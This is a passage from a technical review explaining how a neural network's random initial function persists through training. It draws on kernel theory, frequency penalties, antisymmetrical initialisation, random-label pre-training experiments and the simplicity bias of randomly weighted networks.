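| 20, at multiples of 0.05 | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, repeating | 0.006 |
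| 40, at multiples of 0.025 | eight values per cycle | 0.0004 |

Using ten times as many samples may not reduce the added error at all, as the third row shows, while using twenty times as many removes about 95% of it. The added error depends on the gap between samples relative to the wavelength, so the same initial function can ruin the fit on one data set and do no harm on another.

### What it costs to change each frequency

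The kernel norm becomes easier to interpret when it is written in terms of frequencies. Luo and colleagues did this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose biases (the constants added to each unit's input) spread over a wide range. Among all functions that fit the data, the trained one minimises

$$\int\frac{|\hat f(k)-\hat f_0(k)|^2}{\gamma(k)}\,dk,\qquad \gamma(k)=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{r^3}{16\pi^4|k|^{d+3}}+\frac{a^2r}{4\pi^2|k|^{d+1}}\right].$$

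Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $a$ is a unit's output weight and $r$ is the length of its vector of input weights. The average is over the random initial weights. Luo and colleagues get this form by dropping a further term that comes from training the input weights, because they found that term too complicated to analyse. They report that the simplified version still predicts trained networks accurately.

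With one input, $1/\gamma$ grows between the second and fourth power of frequency. The penalty for changing the function at 5 cycles per unit of x is therefore between 100 and 10,000 times the penalty for an equal change at 0.5 cycles per unit.

This penalty applies to the difference between the trained function and the initial one. If the initial function is zero, the penalty discourages high frequencies in the trained function itself, so the network interpolates smoothly. If the initial function contains a fast wave, removing it would be a high-frequency change, so the same penalty that people credit with keeping wide networks smooth also keeps the wave in place.

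Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, point out that if the initial function already fits the data, it is the solution, however badly it behaves elsewhere. For an initial function of zero, they bound the test error by the frequency-weighted norm of the target $f$ divided by the square root of the number of examples. By the equivalence above, the same bound holds for any other initial function $f_0$, with $f-f_0$ in place of $f$. A high-frequency initial function therefore loosens the bound even for a very smooth target.

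They trained an ordinary network on a high-frequency target, the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each 1 or −1. Changing any one input flips the sign of the output, so the function varies as quickly as possible. The network fitted all the training examples but got 38% of the test examples right, where guessing would get 50%.

The frequency formula also predicts whole trained functions. In one dimension, Zhang, Luo and co-authors trained networks of 40,000 units from two distributions of initial weights, and the predicted and trained curves nearly coincided in both cases. The prediction was similarly accurate for 160,000 units on the XOR problem, a classic test with two inputs and four training points. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2019) compares an earlier version of the formula with trained networks at 1,600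 points on the same problem, and shows that the discrepancy shrinks as units are added. These checks support the theory well for shallow, very wide networks with few inputs.

### The correction is a spline

In a network with a single input, if the $1/k^2$ part of $\gamma$ dominates, training minimises the total squared difference in slope between the trained and initial functions, and the correction consists of straight lines between the training points. If the $1/k^4$ part dominates, training minimises the total squared difference in second derivative, and the correction is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the training points.

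Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out the second case in detail. They considered a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on squared error. After subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels, they proved that the trained function is close to the interpolating function that minimises

$$\int\frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\,\bigl(f''(x)-f_0''(x)\bigr)^2\,dx .$$

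The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The curvature penalty, $1/\zeta$, sets how strongly bending the function is penalized at each point.

The penalty for bending the function at x comes from the change in output weights that the bend requires. A ReLU unit with input weight $w$ and bias $b$ bends at the point where $wx+b=0$. In Jin and Montúfar's set-up, training moves the output weights much more than the other parameters. Suppose $m$ units bend near x, all with input weights of size $|w|$. To add a bend of size $B$ there with the smallest total squared change in output weights, the units must share it equally. Each output weight then changes by $B/(m|w|)$, and the total squared change is $B^2/(mw^2)$. The same bend therefore needs a smaller change where more units bend and where their input weights are larger. This is why $\zeta(x)$ is the density of bends at x multiplied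 by the average squared input weight of the units that bend there.

The distribution of the initial weights and biases determines the penalty on curvature at each x. If the input weights and biases both follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, $\zeta(x)$ is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$, so the penalty is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. If they are uniform over suitable ranges, the penalty is constant around zero and the correction is an ordinary cubic spline. Jin and Montúfar show how to choose the distribution to produce almost any curvature penalty. Someone who expected the target to bend sharply in one region could therefore choose a distribution that penalizes curvature less there.

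With several inputs and a suitable uniform distribution, the correction is

$$f_\infty(x)-f_0(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n\lambda_j\,|x-x_j|^3+\text{a linear function}.$$

In Jin and Montúfar's set-up, the penalty grows as $|k|^{d+3}$, which matches the steeper part of Luo and colleagues' formula. That part comes from training the output weights. The other part comes from training the biases, which hardly move in this set-up.

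The sum has one coefficient per training example, no matter how many parameters the network has. Training can only add smooth curves of this form to the initial function, so it can't cancel a wave that oscillates many times between neighbouring training points.

Stopping training early leaves even more of the initial function in the solution. Jin and Montúfar show that after t steps, the network approximately minimises the sum of the squared training errors and the curvature penalty, with the penalty divided by a multiple of t. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the function stays close to $f_0$. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues find a similar effect when the loss penalises distance from the initial weights. This penalty adds a constant β to the diagonal of $K(X,X)$ in the formula. With one training example whose kernel value is 1, training with β = 1 corrects only half of the initial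 error.

### Two channels of influence

The initial weights affect the trained function by determining both the initial function $f_0$ and the kernel $K$, which controls how training interpolates between examples.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the standard result that, at infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights because it averages over so many units, while the initial function stays random. Two infinitely wide networks with the same design but different random draws therefore share the zero-start solution $\mathcal I[y]$, and any difference between them after training comes entirely from their remainders.

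Changing the distribution of the weights can affect the solution through both the initial function and the kernel, but sometimes it does so through only one of them. In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no output bias, doubling every weight and bias multiplies both the initial function and the kernel by 4, but the kernel's factor cancels in $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$. The zero-start solution therefore stays the same, while the remainder grows by a factor of 4 and its contribution to the mean squared error grows by a factor of 16. For this network, in the kernel regime, a larger initialisation scale harms the final fit only through the initial function.

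The separation is less clean in tanh networks. In Luo and colleagues' formula for tanh units, the penalty for changing frequency $k$ grows roughly as $\exp(2\pi^2|k|/r)$, where $r$ is the size of the input weights. Each additional cycle per unit of $x$ multiplies the penalty by about 370 million when $r = 1$, but only by about 7 when $r = 10$. Large input weights therefore give the network a high-frequency start and also make high frequencies far easier for training to change.

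That second effect isn't necessarily beneficial. A kernel that can remove fast waves with a small-norm change can also add them with one, so the zero-start solution may itself be jagged between the training points. This may be why the Gaussian network that Ramasinghe and colleagues pre-trained on a constant later learned a jagged curve. If so, no one could have predicted the jaggedness from the spectrum of its flat initial function.

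### Starting from zero with the same kernel

To measure the first channel alone, an experimenter needs to remove the initial function without changing the kernel. Very small initial weights don't achieve this, because they shrink the initial function but also shrink and reshape the kernel. They also make training very slow, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is antisymmetrical initialisation. It uses two copies of the network with identical initial weights and subtracts one from the other:

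$$f_{\text{ASI}}(x)=\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}f(x,\theta)-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}f(x,\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\theta\ \text{at the start}.$$

The two copies' outputs cancel at every input, so the initial function is exactly zero. Their gradients don't cancel, because the copies have separate parameters. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the combined network has the same kernel as the original. During training the copies stop being identical, and the difference between their outputs becomes the learned function. This method doubles the number of parameters.

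The first test trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units on ten samples of sin(4x) between −1 and 1. The network's initial weights were ten times the usual size, which made the initial function roughly a thousand times as large as usual because the output depends on the product of three layers of weights. The ordinary network fitted the ten points with a fluctuating curve, while the antisymmetrical one gave a much flatter curve. Theorem 2 accurately predicted the ordinary network's output between the points.

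A separate plot of the remainder, magnified twenty times, shows rapid fluctuations. This is direct evidence that the high frequencies are what survives. But it comes from one example with one input, and even with these huge weights the remainder was small compared with the initial function.

The antisymmetrical network also trained faster. A control experiment tested whether the extra parameters were responsible, using a network doubled in the same way but with independent random weights in the two copies. The control's loss fell much more slowly than the antisymmetrical network's.

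The second test used the Boston housing network from earlier, with 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 100,000 units and initial weights five times the usual size, and evaluated it on 106 further examples. Theorem 2 again closely predicted the ordinary network's test outputs. The antisymmetrical network gave clearly different outputs and a much lower test error. So removing the initial function can substantially improve the solution on real data when the kernel stays nearly fixed. However, this data set is small, and the theory predicts the largest benefit for small data sets.

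The MNIST test went beyond the theory, using a network with four hidden layers of 400 units, trained with cross-entropy and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With antisymmetrical initialisation, training and test accuracy both passed 90% after a single pass through the data, and the paper reports better generalisation. It acknowledges that the advantage is greatest early in training, since the influence of the initial function shrinks as training goes on. The learning rate was only 0.0000002, which would prolong that early phase. The result is good evidence that a random initial function hinders learning at first, but weaker evidence that it changes the solution the network eventually reaches.

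None of the three tests isolates frequency, because antisymmetrical initialisation removes the slow parts of the initial function along with the fast ones.

### How quickly more data removes the penalty

The added error in Theorem 3 vanishes as the training examples become dense, but this can take an enormous amount of data when there are many input dimensions. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) shows that for very wide ReLU networks with standard random weights, the squared error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of input dimensions. This holds even for a very smooth target and the best possible stopping time.

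With ten inputs, halving the error takes at least 20 times as much data. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, it takes about 262 doublings of the data set. An antisymmetrical start, called mirrored initialisation, avoids this growth in the data needed. With it, halving the error takes about four times as much data for any number of inputs, provided the target has a finite kernel norm.

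The difference arises because the initial function is too rough for the kernel. With two or more inputs, Chen and colleagues' result implies that a random initial function has an infinite kernel norm, so no finite change in the weights could reproduce it exactly or cancel it. This is a problem for the idea that ReLU networks generalise well because they start with low-frequency functions. Their initial functions may be mostly low-frequency, as Ramasinghe and colleagues found, but the high-frequency tail is still heavy enough to dominate the error in the long run.

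Standard networks with random starts learn MNIST from tens of thousands of images. Chen and colleagues conclude that kernel theory may not fully explain why real networks perform so well. Real networks may leave the kernel regime and remove more of the initial function than the formula predicts. The theorem also assumes inputs that fill a region of $d$ dimensions, whereas images of digits vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Finally, the bound describes only how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is. Even a penalty that declines slowly can be negligible at any realistic number of examples if the initial function is small.

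## What happens when a network is deliberately started with high frequencies?

In very wide networks, the parts of the initial function that survive training are mostly high-frequency, and on average they raise the test error. Ramasinghe and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks of ordinary width, first with one-input curves and then with image classifiers.

In their Experiment 1, they fitted ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks of increasing depth to eight widely spaced samples of 3 sin(0.4πx) + 5 sin(0.2πx), a sum of two slow waves. Each hidden layer had 256 units. All the networks started from Xavier initialisation, a standard method that sets the size of the random weights according to the number of units in neighbouring layers.

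The ReLU networks produced a smooth curve at every depth, while the Gaussian and sine networks produced increasingly erratic curves as layers were added. The initial spectra followed the same pattern, with only the Gaussian and sine networks gaining high frequencies with depth. But this correlation doesn't show that the initial spectrum caused the erratic curves, because changing the type of unit or the number of layers also changes the tangent kernel. The deeper Gaussian and sine networks might have interpolated badly from any initial weights. A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the initial weights.

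### One slow wave, four starts

Experiment 3 comes closer to this. The target was sin(πx), sampled once per unit of x, and the networks had four layers of 256 neurons. The lowest-frequency wave that fits these samples is sin(πx) itself, at 0.5 cycles per unit of x, so the trained function needs no higher frequencies.

| Network | Start | Initial frequencies above 0.5 | Trained function |
|---|---|---|---|
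| ReLU | Xavier weights | very weak | smooth, matches sin(πx) |
| ReLU | pre-trained on sin(10πx) | a spike at 5 | slow wave plus the fast one |
| Gaussian | Xavier weights | strong | jagged |
| Gaussian | small random weights | very weak | smooth |

The pre-trained ReLU network fitted every sample by adding a spike at 0.5. It did not change the spike at 5, which causes no error at these samples.

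Even so, learning the slow wave could have accidentally destroyed the fast one. These networks are much narrower than the ones in the exact theory, and Rahaman and co-authors found that high frequencies are fragile.

This result leaves open whether training would remove a fast wave that does cause training error. A later experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues bears on that question, though it was designed mainly to study the flatness of solutions. They generated 20 random targets, each a sum of two waves with at most one cycle per unit of x, and took eight evenly spaced samples of each between x = 0 and x = 10. Before fitting these samples, they pre-trained a ReLU network on sin(6πx). If the samples include both endpoints, this wave ranges from −0.97 to 0.97 across them, so the network started with a large training error. It still ended with a rough curve, whereas the same network interpolated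 smoothly when started from Xavier weights. They don't report how much of the original wave remained, so some of the roughness could be new.

### A flat start that ends jagged

The two Gaussian networks in Experiment 3 are weaker evidence than the two ReLU networks because smaller weights also make the kernel smoother, which would give a smoother curve from any initial function.

A counterexample in the appendix of the same paper shows that this concern is real. As described earlier, a Gaussian network pre-trained to output a constant later learned a jagged curve from samples of two slow waves. Ramasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the samples of sin(πx) from Experiment 3. The network started from a flat function, which has no high frequencies. Training added the spike at 0.5 needed to fit the samples, but it also added higher frequencies, and the resulting curve wasn't smooth.

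So a low-frequency start doesn't guarantee a smooth solution. Ramasinghe and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a small difference in learning speed between low and high frequencies. But learning speeds depend on the kernel, so if they're right, the initial spectrum alone doesn't determine the solution.

The counterexample also makes the cause of the jagged result from Xavier weights uncertain. That Gaussian network may have kept its initial high frequencies, or its kernel may have been one that would produce a jagged curve even if the initial function were zero. Antisymmetrical initialisation, which removes only the initial function, could distinguish these possibilities, but Ramasinghe and colleagues didn't try it.

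Pre-training the ReLU network on a fast wave must have changed its kernel too. But the extra spike in the final spectrum was at exactly the frequency of that wave, and it was there before the second round of training began. A changed kernel doesn't easily explain that, so the pre-trained ReLU network is the best evidence in the paper that initial high frequencies survive in networks of ordinary width.

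### Random labels as a high-frequency start

Giving an image classifier a high-frequency start is harder. The obvious way to extend the one-dimensional method is to pre-train on a product of sine waves, one for each input, but this product shrinks toward zero as inputs are added because most of the sines are smaller than 1 in magnitude. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input numbers. If each sine covers its whole range evenly, the product of 3,072 of them has a typical size of about $10^{-462}$, so training a network on it would amount to training on zero.

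Ramasinghe and colleagues instead pre-trained their classifiers on the training images with randomly shuffled labels. Two similar photographs of a cat might then have the labels "ship" and "frog", so a network that fits both has to change its output quickly between them. (A single wave along one direction in image space wouldn't shrink to zero either, and it would have put in a known frequency.)

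They checked this substitute in two ways. The first used a four-layer ReLU network with a single input, whose spectrum is easy to compute. They trained it on random noise with squared error, and on noise divided into two or four classes. In all three cases, the network ended with more high-frequency energy than an untrained one. For the image classifiers they chose cross-entropy, because deep networks took impractically long to fit random labels with squared error.

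The second check used the image classifiers themselves. For a batch of training images, they measured how strongly the average of the network's outputs responds to a small change in each pixel. These input gradients are related to the spectrum. With one input,

$$\max_x\left|\frac{df}{dx}\right|\le 2\pi\int |k|\,|\hat f(k)|\,dk ,$$

so a function with steep slopes must have a large value on the right, where high frequencies count for more. Networks trained on random labels had much larger input gradients than networks with Xavier weights.

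The comparison with an untrained network doesn't show how much of the increase in gradients comes from faster variation and how much from larger outputs. Multiplying a function by ten also multiplies its gradients by ten, without changing its mix of frequencies. Cross-entropy training increases a network's outputs whichever labels it uses, so a network trained on correct labels would probably also have larger gradients than an untrained one. The one-dimensional spectra are better evidence that fitting noise adds high frequencies.

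### Test accuracy after memorising noise

In Experiment 4, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained nine well-known image classifiers on correct labels, once from random weights and once from weights already trained to fit random labels. They didn't use data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images, because they count it as explicit regularisation. The networks reached 100% training accuracy from both starts, so the test scores compare solutions that fit the training labels equally well.

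All nine classifiers did worse from the random-label start on all three smaller data sets. The table gives test accuracy for four of the classifiers, with the ordinary start first and the random-label start second. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% → 69.0% | 52.1% → 42.0% | 43.6% → 26.7% | 66.9% → 49.2% |
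| VGG16 | 88.2% → 71.6% | 56.9% → 36.3% | 41.0% → 21.8% | 68.2% → 55.5% |
| DenseNet | 86.7% → 80.9% | 57.8% → 46.6% | 48.9% → 28.2% | not tested |
| ConvMixer | 86.7% → 49.3% | 61.2% → 26.4% | 45.4% → 27.8% | 74.2% → 45.7% |

Each figure except ImageNet's is an average over five runs, with standard deviations below two percentage points. The drops are too large and consistent to be due to chance. They also occur on ImageNet, so the effect isn't limited to small images or small data sets.

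The drop in accuracy varies widely by network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet lost 6 points and ConvMixer lost 37. DenseNet's advantage didn't carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where it lost 21 points and ConvMixer lost 18. Ramasinghe and colleagues don't test whether the networks that gained the most high-frequency energy from pre-training also lost the most accuracy, as would be expected if high frequencies cause the damage.

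### What the swapped-label control rules out

Memorising random labels does more to a network than add high frequencies. The wrong labels may also be hard to unlearn, which would be a simpler explanation. To test this, Ramasinghe and colleagues pre-trained two of the networks on fixed, swapped labels and then retrained them on the correct ones. Their description is brief, but they presumably swapped the names of whole classes, so that every cat was labelled "dog", for example, since otherwise the control would be the same as the random-label condition.

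After this pre-training, ResNet-18 reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 82.4% it reached from an ordinary start. ConvMixer reached 85.3%, compared with 86.7% from an ordinary start. So prior training and the need to replace learned labels reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

But the control doesn't isolate frequency. A network that calls every cat a "dog" has still learned to recognise cats, so it starts the second round with features that suit the real task. Its weights have probably also grown less than a random-label network's, since regular labels are easier to fit than noise. It would help to know the input gradients of the swapped-label networks, because if they were as large as those of the random-label networks, gradient size would not predict the damage.

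Ramasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot guarantee that no other adversarial effects" accompanied the high frequencies, and they leave the question to future work. Their 2022 preprint did not include this caveat or the swapped-label control.

### Other groups' random-label experiments

The drop in accuracy itself is not in doubt, because other groups had already found it. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested four architectures on four image data sets. With plain SGD, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.8% to 56.0% after random-label pre-training, although it still fitted every training example. (Momentum, augmentation or a penalty on large weights undid most of the damage.)

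The same paper illustrates the damage this can do with two well-separated clusters of 50 points each in a plane. A small ReLU network trained from random weights learned a simple boundary far from both clusters. When the network was first trained to fit random labels, which required a very convoluted boundary, it still learned to classify all the points correctly. But its boundary remained unnecessarily complex and ran close to some of the points, much as the fast wave survived in the one-dimensional example.

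Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out some of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy its own random label. More copies led to lower test accuracy after the later training with plain SGD. This fits the frequency explanation well, because fitting different labels to nearly identical images requires a function that changes very quickly. However, more copies mean more noise to memorise, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to frequency.

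Training stayed close to the bad start, which was a set of weights learned from random labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the distance between the starting and final weights was 21% of the final weights' overall size, compared with 95% from an ordinary start. Part of this difference arises because ordinary initial weights are small, so the final weights consist almost entirely of what training added, whereas the random-label weights had already grown. Still, the result is what one would expect if gradient descent makes the smallest change that fits the labels.

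### Larger weights as a rival explanation

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained from the random-label start also ended with larger weights. They were more likely to misclassify an image after tiny changes to it, which suggests a smaller margin.

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, offer an explanation based on weight size. They pre-trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the labels randomly swapped between images, then trained it on the correct labels. For a fair comparison, they used the version of each network whose training loss was closest to 0.006. Test performance got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels in pre-training rose. It also got worse when they skipped pre-training and drew larger initial weights.

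Training loss showed no clear relationship to test loss until each layer's weights were divided by their overall size, which leaves a ReLU network's classifications unchanged but changes its loss. After this correction, training loss predicted test loss almost perfectly. On this account, a bad start hurts because the network reaches a low training loss through large weights rather than by separating the classes well.

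It is hard to choose between this explanation and the one based on frequency, because a ReLU network generally needs large weights to produce high frequencies. Reducing the weights after pre-training can help. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pre-trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, scaled the weights back to their initial size, and then trained on 25,000 different images. Final test accuracy on real labels was still lower than from an ordinary start.

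The researchers mention this loss only in passing and don't investigate it. Large starting weights can't fully explain it, because they had removed those weights. A conflict between the old and new labels of the same image can't either, because the two sets of images didn't overlap.

The rescaling results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest frequency explanation, in which the only damage is a leftover wave added to the final function. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the weights of all 14 layers by 10% reduces the output by 77%, including any fast-varying function the network had memorised. If that leftover wave were the only damage, shrinking it should shrink the damage. The damage that remained may come from changes to the network's features, and so to its kernel, though it is unclear how much the rescaling had removed.

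### Memorising noise also changes the features

Maennel and colleagues mainly studied training speed, and found that random-label pre-training usually made later training faster. They traced the speed-up to the early layers. During pre-training, the first layer's weights line up with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most, whatever the labels are. They proved this for Gaussian inputs. In a simple network, drawing new first-layer weights with the same statistics as the pre-trained weights reproduced almost all of the speed-up.

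With a different initialisation scale and number of random classes, pre-training slowed later learning instead, because many ReLU units in the later layers had stopped responding to most images. This left the network with less usable capacity. The slowdown was smaller in wider networks. It is an example of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things after earlier training, rather than an effect of frequency.

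Other measurements confirm that memorising noise changes a network's internal layers, in both helpful and harmful ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers have a much higher rank when a network is trained on random labels instead of true ones, meaning their weights use many more independent directions. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests how well each layer's activity separates the true classes. In every network trained on corrupted labels, at least one layer separated them better than the same layer of an untrained network.

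Random-label pre-training can improve the final result. In *Unsupervised Learning of Initialization in Deep Neural Networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2023), networks pre-trained on random labels were then trained on two-way classifications of MNIST digits. The pre-training could hurt when a task had 50 labelled examples, but it helped when there were 400. A leftover wave should do less harm as the data become denser, which fits the harm appearing only with 50 examples. It can't explain why the pre-trained networks did better than ordinary ones with 400, so useful features learned in pre-training are the more likely reason for that improvement.

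### Bad starts without label noise

Pre-training on correct labels can also reduce accuracy, so high frequencies from memorised noise are not the only problem. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training images with correct labels, then continued on all of them. Accuracy on held-out images was 51.7% with SGD and 74.4% with Adam, compared with 56.2% and 78.0% when they trained on all the images from random weights. The networks fitted the training data fully in both cases.

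These losses are smaller than those from random labels. Even a few passes through the first half of the data caused some damage, and according to spectral bias, a network learns mostly low frequencies that early. This suggests that a starting point can be harmful without many high frequencies, but it is only an inference, because Ash and Adams didn't measure spectra. High frequencies could still explain the losses in networks that fit half the images perfectly, since those networks have to fit the unusual images too.

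Ash and Adams closed the gap by shrinking all the weights toward zero and adding a little random noise before the second round of training. In a simple ReLU network, the shrinking would make the initial function smaller, which fits the idea that the initial function is the problem. ResNet-18, however, has batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and largely compensates for smaller weights. Ash and Adams suggest instead that their method works because it evens out the gradients, which are otherwise much larger for new images than for images the network has already learned.

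A more serious difficulty for the frequency explanation comes from Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 700 passes with wrong labels, constantly changing labels or too few images, and then for 800 passes on the full, correct data. They varied how much of the first data set was correct. After the first stage, they also trained only a new final layer on the correct data to test how useful the network's features were.

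Final accuracy dropped markedly when the early features were moderately useful, supporting around 60% accuracy, but hardly suffered when they were almost useless, supporting about 30%. Igl and colleagues conclude that networks reuse old features that are good enough to keep but worse than the ones they would otherwise learn. If high frequencies had caused the drop, memorising entirely wrong labels should have done the most damage.

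This seems to contradict Liao and colleagues, who found that more label noise always made things worse. The training methods may explain the difference. Igl and colleagues used momentum and a penalty on large weights. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, either of these alone repaired most of the damage from random labels. Training may therefore have erased the effects of the noisiest starts but kept the partly useful features, which were also harmful.

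## Do untrained networks favour simple functions, and does that explain generalisation?

Each random draw of a network's weights gives a function, and some functions come up far more often than others. The probability distribution over these functions is called the function prior. A network that has memorised random labels starts its next round of training from a function that ordinary random weights would almost never produce.

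The function prior could explain good generalisation even if training erased every detail of the initial function. Suppose most random networks compute simple functions, and so do most of the few that fit the training data. A training method that picked at random from the networks that fit would then usually end at a simple function.

A trace of the initial function that survives training, such as a leftover ripple, is specific to one run. In the kernel regime, networks with different random initial weights keep different traces, which cancel when the trained functions are averaged over many runs. The prior's preference for some functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights, so it is the same in every run and survives averaging. Evidence that training erases initial ripples therefore doesn't count against this preference, and ripples need not survive even if the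 preference is strong.

In very wide networks, though, the two are mathematically close. The initial function of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Let Σ be the covariance of those outputs. Keeping only the initial functions that pass through the training points gives what statisticians call the posterior distribution. A standard result about Gaussians gives a way to sample from it by correcting an arbitrary initial function:

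$$f_{\text{post}}(x)=f_0(x)+\Sigma(x,X)\,\Sigma(X,X)^{-1}\,(y-f_0(X)).$$

This is the formula for a trained network in the kernel regime, with Σ in place of the tangent kernel K. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, and they all start with the same variance, K is proportional to Σ. Each run from a random start then gives an exact sample from the posterior. The trained networks differ because their starting weights differ, and their spread is the posterior uncertainty. When the hidden weights train too, K and Σ generally differ, so gradient descent may favour different functions from those the prior favours.

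### From random weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) starts from the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of a network's parameters. Many settings can give the same function, and the number of such settings varies greatly from one function to another.

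A single unit shows this. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen settings give a constant output. Eleven other functions, including AND and OR, come from one setting each, and the remaining three, including XOR, come from none. A random setting therefore gives a constant function 59% of the time, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant.

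Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that in large networks the favoured functions are the simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function's list of outputs. No general method can compute this length, so they substitute an estimate $\tilde K(f)$ based on how well a standard compression algorithm shortens the list. If $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give the function $f$, their bound is

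$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The bound holds because likely functions have short descriptions. A code can give shorter codewords to the functions that random weights produce more often, so a function with probability 1/1,000 gets a codeword of about ten bits. Anyone who knows the network's design can build this code, so the design plus those ten bits completely describes the function. If the design is simple to describe, a function with no short description can't be likely.

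This argument only limits how likely complex functions can be. It doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that the map is biased. They therefore tested for bias experimentally, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 units, seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

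They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(89r)$, so the most common one came up about 1% of the time. Under a uniform distribution, we wouldn't expect to see the same function twice. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

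### What a biased prior would guarantee

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the prior to test error with a theorem from learning theory. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that a random network fits all $m$ training examples. Suppose someone draws networks at random and keeps one only if it fits. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the expected test error $\epsilon$ of the networks they keep satisfies

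$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 1,000 examples, two classes and $\delta=0.05$, the expected error is at most about 10% if one random network in $10^{43}$ fits the labels. If the labels were coin flips, only about one network in $10^{301}$ would fit them, and the bound would be about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Good generalisation requires only that random networks fit the real labels much more often than they would fit arbitrary ones.

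The theorem covers networks drawn at random, not networks trained by gradient descent. To apply it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", which they present as an informal assumption. The case for the prior depends heavily on it, because if gradient descent tended to find unusual networks among those that fit the data, we couldn't predict much about its solutions from the prior.

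### Which components make random networks simple

The Boolean experiment used ReLU units only. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many designs, using networks that take two inputs so that the whole function fits in a picture. They drew random weights, evaluated the network on a grid of 64 by 64 points, and calculated the average frequency of the result, weighted by strength:

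$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k|\hat f(k)|\,|k|}{\sum_k|\hat f(k)|}.$$

A function with nine parts of frequency 1 and one part of frequency 10 scores 1.9. They also measured compressibility, and the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the function. The measures agreed closely on random networks. (They needn't agree in general: the high-frequency parity function has a very short description.)

| Component | Complexity of random networks |
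|---|---|
| ReLU units | low at every depth and weight size |
| Close relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | very low for all these units, at any depth |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer | no longer depends on weight size |
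| Gating, which multiplies two signals together | higher, even with ReLU units |
| More units per layer | no change |

Almost every random ReLU network that Teney and colleagues sampled was simple. They suggest that this is part of why ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular, though researchers usually credit these components with making training numerically easier. They also found that untrained GPT-2 language models, which are built from similar parts, generate repetitive and compressible text. Swapping the units or rescaling the signals affected the text's complexity much as it affected the complexity of the small networks.

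Only some network designs, therefore, have a prior that favours simple functions. These are the designs people use for most tasks, which is one reason to take the prior seriously as an explanation of generalisation.

However, the measure $C$ ignores the overall size of the function, because dividing by the total strength cancels it. Scaling up all the weights in a ReLU network without biases leaves $C$ unchanged but enlarges the remainder that survives training in the kernel regime. A ReLU prior can therefore be equally simple at every weight size even though larger weights do more damage.

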